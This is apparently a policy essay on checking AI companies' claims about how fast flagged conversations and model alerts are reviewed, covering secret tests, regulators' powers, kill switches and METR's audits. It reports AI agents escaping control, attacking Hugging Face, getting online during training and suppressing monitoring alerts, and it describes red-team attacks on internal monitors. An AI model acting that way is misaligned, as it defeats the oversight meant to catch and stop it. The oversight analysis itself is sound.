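Anyone testing an AI company could end up in the same argument. The tester should record everything and needs a written script that specifies when the clock starts, what the tester must do and what counts as a failure. The script also has to cover technical faults. CMS once threw out a failed test call to another insurer, Elevance, because it couldn't tell whose equipment was to blame. A parental alert can end up in a spam folder or go to a phone with no signal, so the tester should first confirm that the phone and the email account receive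 ordinary notices.

CMS also made the dispute worse by making so much depend on one call. Becker's reported in *UnitedHealthcare beats CMS in Medicare Advantage star ratings lawsuit* that an official said, in the same month as the ruling, that call centre measures would count for less in ratings from 2026. One well-documented failure can disprove a claim about "every flag", but it is a poor basis for a fine or a ranking.

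### Testing ChatGPT's parental alerts

Parental alerts are the easiest part of ChatGPT's review process to test, because a tester can control both the teen's account and the parent's. A small team of specially trained people reviews each case before an alert goes out, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*. When the feature launched in 2025, parents could expect an alert within hours of a flag, and OpenAI was working to shorten the delay.

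Early tests of OpenAI's parental controls found problems. Testers at the Family Online Safety Institute used a simulated teen account in November 2025, and the institute's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls* lists delayed enforcement among its concerns. Nelson (2026), in *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*, tried repeatedly to trigger an alert and received none. Nelson was writing for a company that sells a child-monitoring app, so the company benefits if parents distrust OpenAI's alerts.

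The largest test came in October 2026. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute received no alerts on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts. Some of those conversations lasted 15 minutes and others up to an hour. The testing produced four alerts in total, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The Institute suspects that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

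If at least 13 new accounts produced no alerts, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 21% of similar cases would produce one. That is a poor result for a safety feature, even though the sample is small. The figure in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) is less useful because a single conversation can contain dozens of prompts, and a parent needs only one alert per conversation.

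OpenAI said the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). After the tests, it also disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account. This could explain missing alerts on an account that the testers had linked that morning, but Fowler reports failures long after those first hours. A parent who links an account because they are worried that night would also want to know about the delay.

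The institute hasn't published how long the four alerts took, so none of this gives a review time. A test of Trusted Contact would be more informative, since its on-screen notice gives the tester a starting time.

### What an outsider can't see

In an invented example, experts agree that each of 40 conversations should lead to an alert, and a tester then sends the conversations from test accounts. To keep the arithmetic simple, the software in this example raises any flag immediately.

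| What happened inside the company | Cases | What the tester saw |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sent an alert within an hour | 8 | A prompt alert |
| Reviewer sent an alert after more than an hour | 4 | A late alert |
| Reviewer dismissed the flag within an hour | 6 | Nothing |
| Reviewer dismissed the flag after more than an hour | 3 | Nothing |
| Flag was still open a day later | 4 | Nothing |
| Software raised no flag | 15 | Nothing |

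From outside, the tester knows that 12 of the 40 conversations led to an alert and that eight of those alerts came within an hour. A critic could say that the system worked on time in 20% of cases, while the company could say that 67% of its alerts were prompt. Neither figure measures how often reviewers decided within an hour, which they did for 14 of the 25 flags, or 56%.

The tester needs the company's records to work that out. The records would also show that the software missed 15 conversations and that reviewers wrongly dismissed nine of the 21 flags they decided on. Those faults are more worrying than the late alerts, and each needs a different remedy.

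### Tests agreed with the board or a regulator

A company that agrees to a test can promise in advance to open its records of the planted cases. These records contain no real user's conversation, so the company can't withhold them for privacy reasons. The tester can then match each case with its flag, reviewer and decision, and in doing so check whether the flag log is complete. Unlike a known-answer case, a planted case can go through the whole process, starting from the user's screen.

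The agreement has to stay vague about timing. The European rounds suggest that even a window of a few weeks reveals too much, so a tester might get permission for a whole year and choose the dates alone. Only a few people at the company, all outside the review team, should know about the cases. The tester could also keep some cases secret from them. If the company does much better on the cases they know about, someone has probably leaked the list.

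For flags about a company's own models, an agreed test is the only option, since outsiders have no access to a model in training. The tester could ask an engineer to run a harmless program that attempts a forbidden connection to a dummy server, then time how long it takes for the alert to fire, staff to be paged and the program to be stopped. In OpenAI's incident of 20 September, staff acknowledged the alert within minutes, but the automatic stop failed. A drill might have exposed that fault before a real incident.

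### False emergencies

Planted emergencies take reviewers' time away from real ones. If a tester added 300 cases to the invented company's 12,400 flags for October, flags would rise by 2.4% and the extra reviews would take 30 hours, at six minutes each. That is manageable if the tester spreads the cases over the month, at about ten a day. But ten in one night, with two reviewers on duty, could delay help for someone who needs it. Serious cases also take longer than six minutes because they go on to investigators.

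The greater danger is that the company refers a test case to someone outside it. In rare cases, OpenAI may alert the police about a teenager in acute distress, according to CyberGuy's *ChatGPT adds parental controls for teens*. Officers might then go to the home of someone who isn't in danger while a real call waits. In an agreed test, someone inside the company can hold the list of planted cases and stop any referral before it goes out, but nobody can do that in a fully secret test.

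Fully secret tests are therefore easiest to justify when the expected last step is a message to the tester's own second phone. Even then, someone should be ready to tell the company immediately if the case goes further, and adults should play the teenagers. Tests about violence are much harder to defend. In July 2026 OpenAI said it would notify parents when it bans a teenager whose account is linked to theirs for breaking its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). Testers could time that notification from outside the company, but to trigger it they would have to write something that looks like a real threat, so they should get the company's agreement to such a test.

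Testers can avoid inventing emergencies by copying the European method and reporting real content. A tester who finds a public chatbot or shared conversation that clearly breaks the rules can report it without wasting anyone's time, then measure how long the reply or removal takes. This covers only reports from users, which are probably a small part of the dangerous cases, but it is cheap and safe enough to do all year.

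One reasonable objection to secret tests is that they deceive reviewers, who already do distressing work and haven't agreed to be tested. A company can partly address this by telling reviewers when it hires them that some cases will be tests, without saying which. Results should also describe the system and not name the person who missed a case. But parents are relying on alerts that may never come, and the company disclosed the delay on new accounts only after outsiders tested them. A few dozen careful tests seem justified to uncover such problems.

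### Bans and recognition

A company may ban a test account for sending the messages the test requires. The tester can observe the ban from outside the company and record when it happened, but it ends the test on that account. If the company links the account to the tester's other accounts, it may ban those too. A researcher who depends on the service for other work therefore has a good reason not to test it.

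The company may also treat testers differently, either because it recognises them or without meaning to. New accounts that discuss only self-harm don't look like ordinary teenagers' accounts, and the October results suggest that an account's history affects whether an alert goes out. Testing new accounts is still worthwhile, because some teenagers in crisis have them. But the tester should report those results separately from results on established accounts, and shouldn't present either as the rate for all users.

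### Legal protection for testers

An adult who registers as a 13-year-old may be breaking the service's terms of use. The company could close the account and might threaten to sue, even if it would be unlikely to win much. Making a false report to the police is a crime in many countries. A tester who never contacts the police may not have made one, but a prosecutor might disagree if the tester expected the company to report the case.

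In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" under which AI companies would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow agreed rules, and not to suspend their accounts. To stop companies from favouring friendly researchers, an independent body such as a university could help decide who qualifies. The idea comes from computer security, where many companies invite outsiders to look for flaws. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal computer crime law. It isn't clear that a slow review would count as a security flaw under that policy.

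Secret tests don't fit easily into such schemes, because registering with the company reveals the test. The researcher could instead register with the independent body, which would hold the test plan and the list of accounts, and would confirm to the company afterwards that the cases were part of a legitimate test. The company's promise would need to cover tests that it learns about only later. That promise couldn't bind the police, which is another reason to keep threats of violence out of unannounced tests.

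The European code avoids much of this problem because the platforms that sign it agree to the monitoring. AI companies could do the same by stating in their terms that approved testers may create accounts under false identities. In return, testers could publish a hash of their plan before they start, so that the company could later check that the plan existed before the test and covered every case. This would make it hard for a tester who ran 60 cases to publish only the 40 that made the company look worst.

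## What can regulators inspect and punish?

An AI company can turn down an auditor or ban a tester more easily than it can turn away a public authority with legal powers. In an inspection, the authority can demand records the company would rather keep private, question staff and sometimes enter the building. If the company refuses or lies, the authority can fine it or take it to court.

With these powers, an inspector could avoid several obstacles that other checkers face. An auditor examining the invented company's 12,400 October flags works under a contract that the company negotiated. An inspector could also read managers' messages about the review queue, interview reviewers without a manager in the room, or arrive at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and count the open flags.

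Legal powers don't guarantee a good inspection. An agency may have nobody who understands the software, and a company can spend a long time contesting an order, as OpenAI is doing with one from British Columbia's privacy commissioner.

### What inspectors catch and miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own inspectors at commercial nuclear plants since the late 1970s. They walk around the site freely, read the operators' logs and watch drills. Problems are much harder to hide from inspectors who are there every working day than from occasional visitors. The NRC reassigns the inspectors after some years so that they don't become too close to the staff.

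Even so, resident inspectors missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that years of leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. A few months earlier, the NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection, but the operator persuaded it to wait, partly by making false statements about how well staff had examined the lid. The NRC relied on the company's account of its own checks even though it had inspectors on site. In 2006, the operator admitted making the false statements and paid $28 million in a deal to avoid prosecution.

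California has considered something similar for AI. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists, among the proposals under consideration, a requirement to embed independent third parties in the companies that build the most advanced models to verify their safety frameworks. After Davis-Besse, it seems important that these third parties look at the flags themselves as well as the company's reports about them.

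Southern Water, a utility in the south of England, sampled its own treated wastewater to show that it was clean enough, and staff could find out the sampling dates in advance. In 2019 Ofwat, the water industry's economic regulator, found that staff had stopped the outflow from some treatment works on those dates, for example by removing wastewater in tankers, so that there was nothing to sample. The misreporting ran from 2010 to 2017. Ofwat fined the company £3 million, and Southern Water agreed to return £123 million to customers, partly to make up for penalties it had escaped.

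An AI company that knew the inspection dates could make its detector less sensitive for a week, so that fewer flags reached the reviewers. Every recorded response time would still be accurate, so an inspector should also ask for the history of the detector's settings and compare the number of flags with the number of messages.

In 2016, during the Environment Agency's separate investigation of Southern Water, employees obstructed officers who went to treatment works to collect records. A court later convicted five of the employees, but a power to demand records is less useful if the records can disappear during a dispute over access.

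### Better behaviour during inspections

Inspection can also change what it measures. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, sends inspectors who arrive without notice and stay for several days. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. It compared those admitted during a visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and the three weeks after.

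Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). That is about 290 fewer deaths among the roughly 245,000 patients admitted in inspection weeks, though the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. At major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was 0.38 percentage points.

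The researchers couldn't establish what staff did differently, because admissions, length of stay and measured safety problems hardly changed. But the effect disappeared when the inspectors left, and the two groups of patients were similar, so closer attention from staff is a plausible explanation. If so, figures from an inspection week will be better than usual even when the visit is unannounced and nobody is cheating.

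An inspector can use the same comparison for flags. Suppose the invented company receives 2,800 flags a week, and an inspector arrives unannounced on Monday 12 October. The inspector later obtains the records for the three weeks before the visit and the three weeks after it.

| Period | Flags | Decided late | Share on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six surrounding weeks | 16,800 | 319 | 98.1% |
| Week of the visit | 2,800 | 20 | 99.3% |

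At the usual rate, about 53 flags would have been late during the week of the visit. Only 20 were, and it was the only week in which the company met its 99% standard. A drop that large is hard to explain by chance, although late flags often cluster on one bad night, so the weekly count varies more than simple arithmetic suggests.

The main advantage of compulsory records over a visit is that they cover work done before the inspector arrived. The weeks before 12 October were already over by then, so nobody could have worked harder during them because of the inspection. The company could only have altered the records afterwards, which a tamper-evident log would reveal.

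### Australia's compulsory questions

Australia has the closest precedent for regulating claims about response times. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, can send a company a notice with specific questions. The company must answer by a deadline or risk a penalty, and the commissioner can publish a summary of the answers.

eSafety sent the first notices in August 2022 to companies including Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Snap. Among other things, it asked how long they took to respond when users reported child sexual abuse material. The answers, which eSafety published that December, ranged from an average of four minutes at Snap to two days at Microsoft. Microsoft took 19 days when a report needed a second review.

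Two days is 720 times as long as four minutes, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the companies run different services, may measure response times from different starting and ending points, and calculated the averages themselves. Still, Microsoft had to report a 19-day delay that it had no obvious reason to publicize. The answers would be easier to compare if eSafety defined response time in its notices.

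X, still called Twitter when it received its notice in February 2023, left some questions blank, including one about how long it took to respond to reports of child sexual exploitation. In October 2023 eSafety fined it A$610,500. X argued that it didn't have to answer because the notice had gone to Twitter Inc., a company that no longer existed after a merger. The Federal Court rejected this argument in 2024, and X lost its appeal in 2025.

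It took more than two years to settle whether X had to answer. The fine was small for a company of X's size, and it punished X for not answering, regardless of how fast its reviews were. The power to punish a company for not answering is still useful, because a company that can ignore the question will probably do so when the answer is embarrassing.

In January 2024 eSafety reported, based on answers to a later notice, that X had become 20% slower at responding to reports of hateful posts and 75% slower for hateful direct messages since Elon Musk bought the company. A company choosing which statistics to publish would have had little reason to include that comparison.

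In October 2025 eSafety extended the method to AI companion chatbots. It sent notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they protect children from harms such as sexual conversations and encouragement of self-harm. A regulator could use the same kind of notice to ask how many conversations a company's software flagged in a given month, how many of those a person read and how long each review took.

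Companies don't always fix weaknesses after a regulator publishes them. In July 2026 eSafety reported on sexual extortion, in which offenders threaten to share someone's intimate images. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech’s response to child sexual abuse*, names Apple, Meta and Google among the companies with significant gaps in detection. According to AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner* (2026), many platforms had declined to close serious gaps, such as not using language analysis to recognise offenders' well-known scripts.

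The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, wants stronger powers. In November, she argued that regulators can't tell from companies' policies and assurances whether safeguards work, and need to examine the underlying systems (Telecompaper, *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*). The same month, an Australian Senate committee reported on a bill that would give online services a general duty of care. The lower house had already amended the bill to cover chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy with children and encourage them to depend on it (Telecompaper, *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*).

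### European powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for companies that make general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and information. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, who may get access to the source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, refusing access or giving misleading information.

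The Act's strictest duties concern "systemic" risks from the most capable models, such as large cyberattacks. These duties apply much more readily to OpenAI's 30-minute alert target than to a reviewer's decision about one teenager's conversation. The Commission could ask how long OpenAI's alerts took in October, on the grounds that a fast response is one of the company's safeguards. Unlike a blog post, the answer would be a statement to a regulator, and OpenAI could be fined if it were wrong.

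It is less clear how far this applies to models in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which the company explains how it meets these laws, covers models it has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally. The agent that got online on 20 September was still in training.

For conversations on ChatGPT, the EU's stronger tool is the Digital Services Act. It lets the Commission require information from a very large service, inspect its premises, copy its records and ask it to explain its systems. The Commission would need to connect response times to a legal duty. The obvious candidate is the duty to reduce serious risks, if OpenAI relies on human review to do that.

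### American deadlines

California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to a California State Assembly analysis, large developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework describing how they handle certain high-risk situations. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, or whether the company follows its framework. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

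A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This ban could cover a false claim about monitoring models with advanced hacking skills, but almost certainly not one about reviewing self-harm flags, since even Tumbler Ridge, where eight people died, is far below the threshold.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours for incident reports and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under both laws, the time limit runs from when the company learns of the incident, so a company whose monitoring misses an incident for three weeks can still report it on time.

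A company can't respond to an alert within 30 minutes if the alert never goes out. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, describes such a case. It says that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI has said it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

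The federal Take It Down Act sets the clearest time limit. Since May 2026, online platforms have had 48 hours from a valid request to remove an intimate image published without the subject's consent. The person who makes the request knows when they sent it and can see when the image disappears, so someone outside the company can measure the response time. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against a platform that doesn't comply. But the law applies to services that mainly host content from their users, and it doesn't cover private conversations that software flags.

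| Law | Deadline in the law | Would it reach a claim about ChatGPT flags? | Would it reach a claim about alerts on the company's own models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" for serious incidents | Only with a link to systemic risk | Probably, for the most capable models |
| EU Digital Services Act | No fixed number of hours | Probably, if review is a way of reducing risk | No |
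| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only with a link to catastrophic risk | Yes, with the same link |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | As in California, from 2027 | As in California, from 2027 |
| Take It Down Act | 48 hours | No | No |

None of these laws requires an AI company to review a flag within a particular time.

### Checking the off switch

On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order on "kill switches" for advanced models. It tells officials to develop such a switch and to check regularly that it works, Stan reports. The order doesn't yet require companies to have one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. It asks a group of experts to consider the idea.

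Under the recommendations released two months later, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

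Shutdown is the easiest part of the response for an inspector to time. The inspector could stand in the room and check OpenAI's 35-second figure. The inspector should also start some drills with a planted alert that staff don't expect, to test the automatic stop, which failed in September. The drills also need to include rented computers. Stan notes that large models run across data centres around the world, and that a company may not control all of them.

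Congress has made less progress. A House bill would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous system to slow down or stop. A Senate bill would leave control of shutdowns with the companies, but one senator blocked it in September. The White House accord signed that month is voluntary.

### Protection for insiders

Employees can often tell inspectors where to look. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and keep the employee informed about what happens.

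The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A person who reads flags about suicide may not qualify, and contractors, whom technology companies often use to review content, do not. Other laws may protect some of these people, but a reviewer earning an hourly wage can't be expected to work out which laws apply.

The November recommendations would extend SB 53's protection to contractors and former employees. The case of Samuel Foote, the retired doctor who complained about Phoenix's waiting lists, is a good argument for including former employees. The recommendations would also cut the time limit for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

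They also suggested that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, much as in the Gujarat experiment. Rif Saurous, who works for the nonprofit evaluator METR, told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to Lost Coast Outpost. These are all still proposals. California's legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December.

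### Suing over safety claims

States can punish false claims without an AI-specific law, because American consumer protection laws generally forbid statements that are likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to them. If a parent let a child use ChatGPT because the company said a person reviews every alert within an hour, the parent would have a strong argument that the promised response time mattered.

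On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI under laws of this kind. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). Iowa's attorney general said OpenAI was "lying to Iowans". The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

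OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated their eight lawsuits, used the same lawyers and filed complaints with large identical passages. The suits therefore shouldn't be counted as eight independent findings. Florida and Texas have also sued over this. Florida's suit, filed in June, alleges that OpenAI had aggressively marketed ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

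These cases are mainly about whether ChatGPT is safe, which is a broad and arguable question. Whether reviewers decided on a flag within an hour is a much narrower question, and a court that obtained the records could answer it by checking how long the decision took.

California's November lawsuit concerns monitoring more directly. It alleges that OpenAI publicly claimed to test experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Suppressed alerts don't worsen a company's measured response times.

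OpenAI said the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July and the safeguards it has strengthened. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The case also gives some idea of how much regulators can learn by demanding records. California served an investigative subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The complaint says that OpenAI has answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the complaint says the company refused to give detailed information about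 all of those incidents.

Lawsuits are also slow, as the Cigna case shows. A settlement can come sooner and, unlike a fine, can require a company to change its practices. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add stronger protections for children to settle claims by nearly every state. A similar settlement with an AI company could set a limit on response times and give an outside monitor access to the flag records.

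### Would penalties make companies vague?

If regulators punish false claims, companies with good lawyers would presumably stop publishing numbers, and outsiders would then know even less than they do now. A prosecutor can show that a company broke a promise to review 99% of flags within an hour, but a company that promises to review them "as quickly as possible" is fairly safe.

OpenAI's documents fit this worry. Its August blog post gives time limits in minutes, but the incident response section of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which SB 53 requires it to follow, mentions only the deadlines that laws already set for reporting to authorities. Under that section, staff follow an internal plan to assess, investigate and escalate potential incidents "as appropriate".

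There may be an innocent reason. The framework could be older than the August rules, or OpenAI may prefer to keep operational details in a plan that it can change quickly. Whatever its reasons were, SB 53 gives OpenAI an incentive to avoid precise promises in the framework, because the company can be caught breaking each one.

A carefully worded claim still carries some legal risk. OpenAI writes that it "strives" to review Trusted Contact notifications in under an hour. If its records showed that reviews usually took six hours and that managers had never tried to shorten them, a state could argue that the sentence misled people about what to expect. That would be harder to prove than a false number, because the state would have to show what the company was aiming for.

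It would be better for the law to require companies to report, every month, how many flags they received, what share a person decided within an hour, and how many are still open. Companies then couldn't protect themselves by being vague. The Australian notices show that a regulator can ask for such numbers, and X's fine shows that it can punish a company for leaving an answer blank. The regulator would also have to define what counts as a flag and a decision, and when the clock starts, or the figures could be as uninformative as OpenAI's European medians.

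Regulators should penalize a false record more heavily than a late review. If the penalties are equal, a company's managers have a reason to change a recorded time of 63 minutes to 59 to meet a one-hour limit. Ofcom's treatment of BT is a better model, because Ofcom punished the company for the retroactive extensions but not for narrowly missing the delivery target.

Small companies might struggle with required reporting, and a badly chosen measure could push reviewers to hurry, as targets did elsewhere. A rule that only requires disclosure is less likely to do this than a legal one-hour limit, because a company with a good reason for taking longer could explain it. I expect some companies would report poor numbers at first. If a regulator punished them heavily for it, companies would soon report better numbers that the regulator couldn't trust.

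## What do outside assessors of AI companies get to see now?

Most outside assessors of AI companies still assess only the companies' models. Anyone with an account can test a released model by sending it questions. The one-hour claim is about the company's operations (its review queue, staff and records), which an outsider can check only if the company or a court grants access. In 2026 a few assessors got inside access, mainly at Anthropic, and six companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors.

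### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would use non-public information to verify the companies' safety claims, and would examine the whole organisation, including how it uses AI internally and how it makes safety decisions. The proposal covers models that behave in unintended ways and chatbots that facilitate self-harm, so the audits would cover flags about either.

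Brundage and colleagues grade audits of AI companies by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the highest level that audits now reach and recommend it as a baseline for all these companies. They recommend that the leading ones soon reach AAL-2, which involves more access, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at its risks. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible.

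These levels are meant for audits of whole companies, so applying them to the one-hour claim involves some guesswork. An AAL-1 auditor might get the monthly figures and an explanation of how the company calculates them, which would be enough to notice that three reviewers could not have read 12,400 flags. An AAL-2 auditor might extract the flags directly from the database, compare the recorded times with other systems and interview reviewers. This seems to be the minimum needed to believe that reviewers decided 99% of flags within an hour.

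It would still leave room for a well-hidden second list. In Phoenix, part of the list was in desk drawers, and an auditor would need something close to AAL-4 to be sure that a company had no equivalent. Checking the literal claim about "every flag" would also require that level, because one hidden late flag makes the claim false. Ruling out deception should be easier for a single queue than for a whole company, especially if the company numbers its flags and publishes hashes of its log.

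Checking response times also takes less access than Brundage and colleagues want for a full audit, which could cover the model's internals, the training process and the allocation of computing power. To check the one-hour claim, an auditor needs the flag records, the detector's settings and time with reviewers. A company would therefore have trouble refusing on the grounds that its model might leak.

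The proposal would also make audit findings expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If a company changed its detector in November and the number of flags doubled, readers could learn little from October's 99% about how the reviewers were coping.

Several of the paper's dozens of authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or work on insurance for them, such as METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. They could gain work or influence if companies adopted the proposal.

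### METR's team inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has had more access inside an AI company than any auditor discussed so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic has given them workspace and equipment, and they can see about as much in its internal tools as the company's own risk teams can.

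METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it also decides whether something belongs in a category. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed the arrangement in September and said the company could withhold security-sensitive, legally privileged and proprietary information. Amodei said that Anthropic could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. That rule is useful, but "proprietary" is broad enough that a company embarrassed by its response times could argue that the word covers them.

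For the one-hour claim, a lot depends on what the risk teams can see. They presumably work with alerts about Anthropic's models and may have no reason to open users' flagged conversations. If so, an evaluator with similar access might not be able to open them either.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

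### What METR has reviewed so far

Five days after the announcement, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

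The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So a careful reader of the public report could have overestimated the monitoring, even with no reason to doubt any sentence in the report.

Jurkovic and colleagues' review didn't test response times or human review, because they worked solely from the internal report, before METR had the new access. They had no alert records to time and couldn't confirm that a person had read an alert. The report they reviewed, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has an appendix on monitoring the company's internal use of its models, with sections on automated checks after the fact and on measures that block actions. Even if a report like this gave a response time, a reviewer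 who saw only the report could judge whether the figure was plausible but couldn't verify it.

For its next assessment, METR had much better access but studied a different subject, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers. This was more than METR had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

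Anthropic's private evidence also gave a different impression from its public statement. The company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the private report gave a central estimate of just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Similarly, a company whose reviewers decide 98.6% of flags on time could write "almost all" or "not yet 99%", and an assessor with the exact number could tell readers which description was fairer.

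METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public did not see it. METR could share its highest-level conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

| METR's work | What METR could draw on | What the company could hold back |
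|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | The internal risk report only | Anything, including the whole review; Anthropic held back nothing |
| Assessment of research speed, 5 November | Internal data and interviews with staff | Any non-public information; Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |
| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's risk teams use them | Information in set categories, but no veto |

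The November assessment had broader redaction terms, possibly because it began two months before Anthropic announced the embedded team. In an earlier project, the participating companies had no right to approve METR's industry-wide report, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

METR has come closest to testing operations, in two short exercises listed in its *Updates*. In one, published in March, a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems for its internal agents. In the other, published in October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same with OpenAI's internal monitoring. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. METR's summaries don't include response times, but in future exercises the testers could record when each alert went out, when someone acknowledged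 it and when someone acted on it. This would add little work and would test the 30-minute limits OpenAI published in August.

### The White House accord

Anthropic gives outside assessors the deepest access, but OpenAI published the time limits. OpenAI may also bring in an auditor under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement released on 29 September. The accord calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work.

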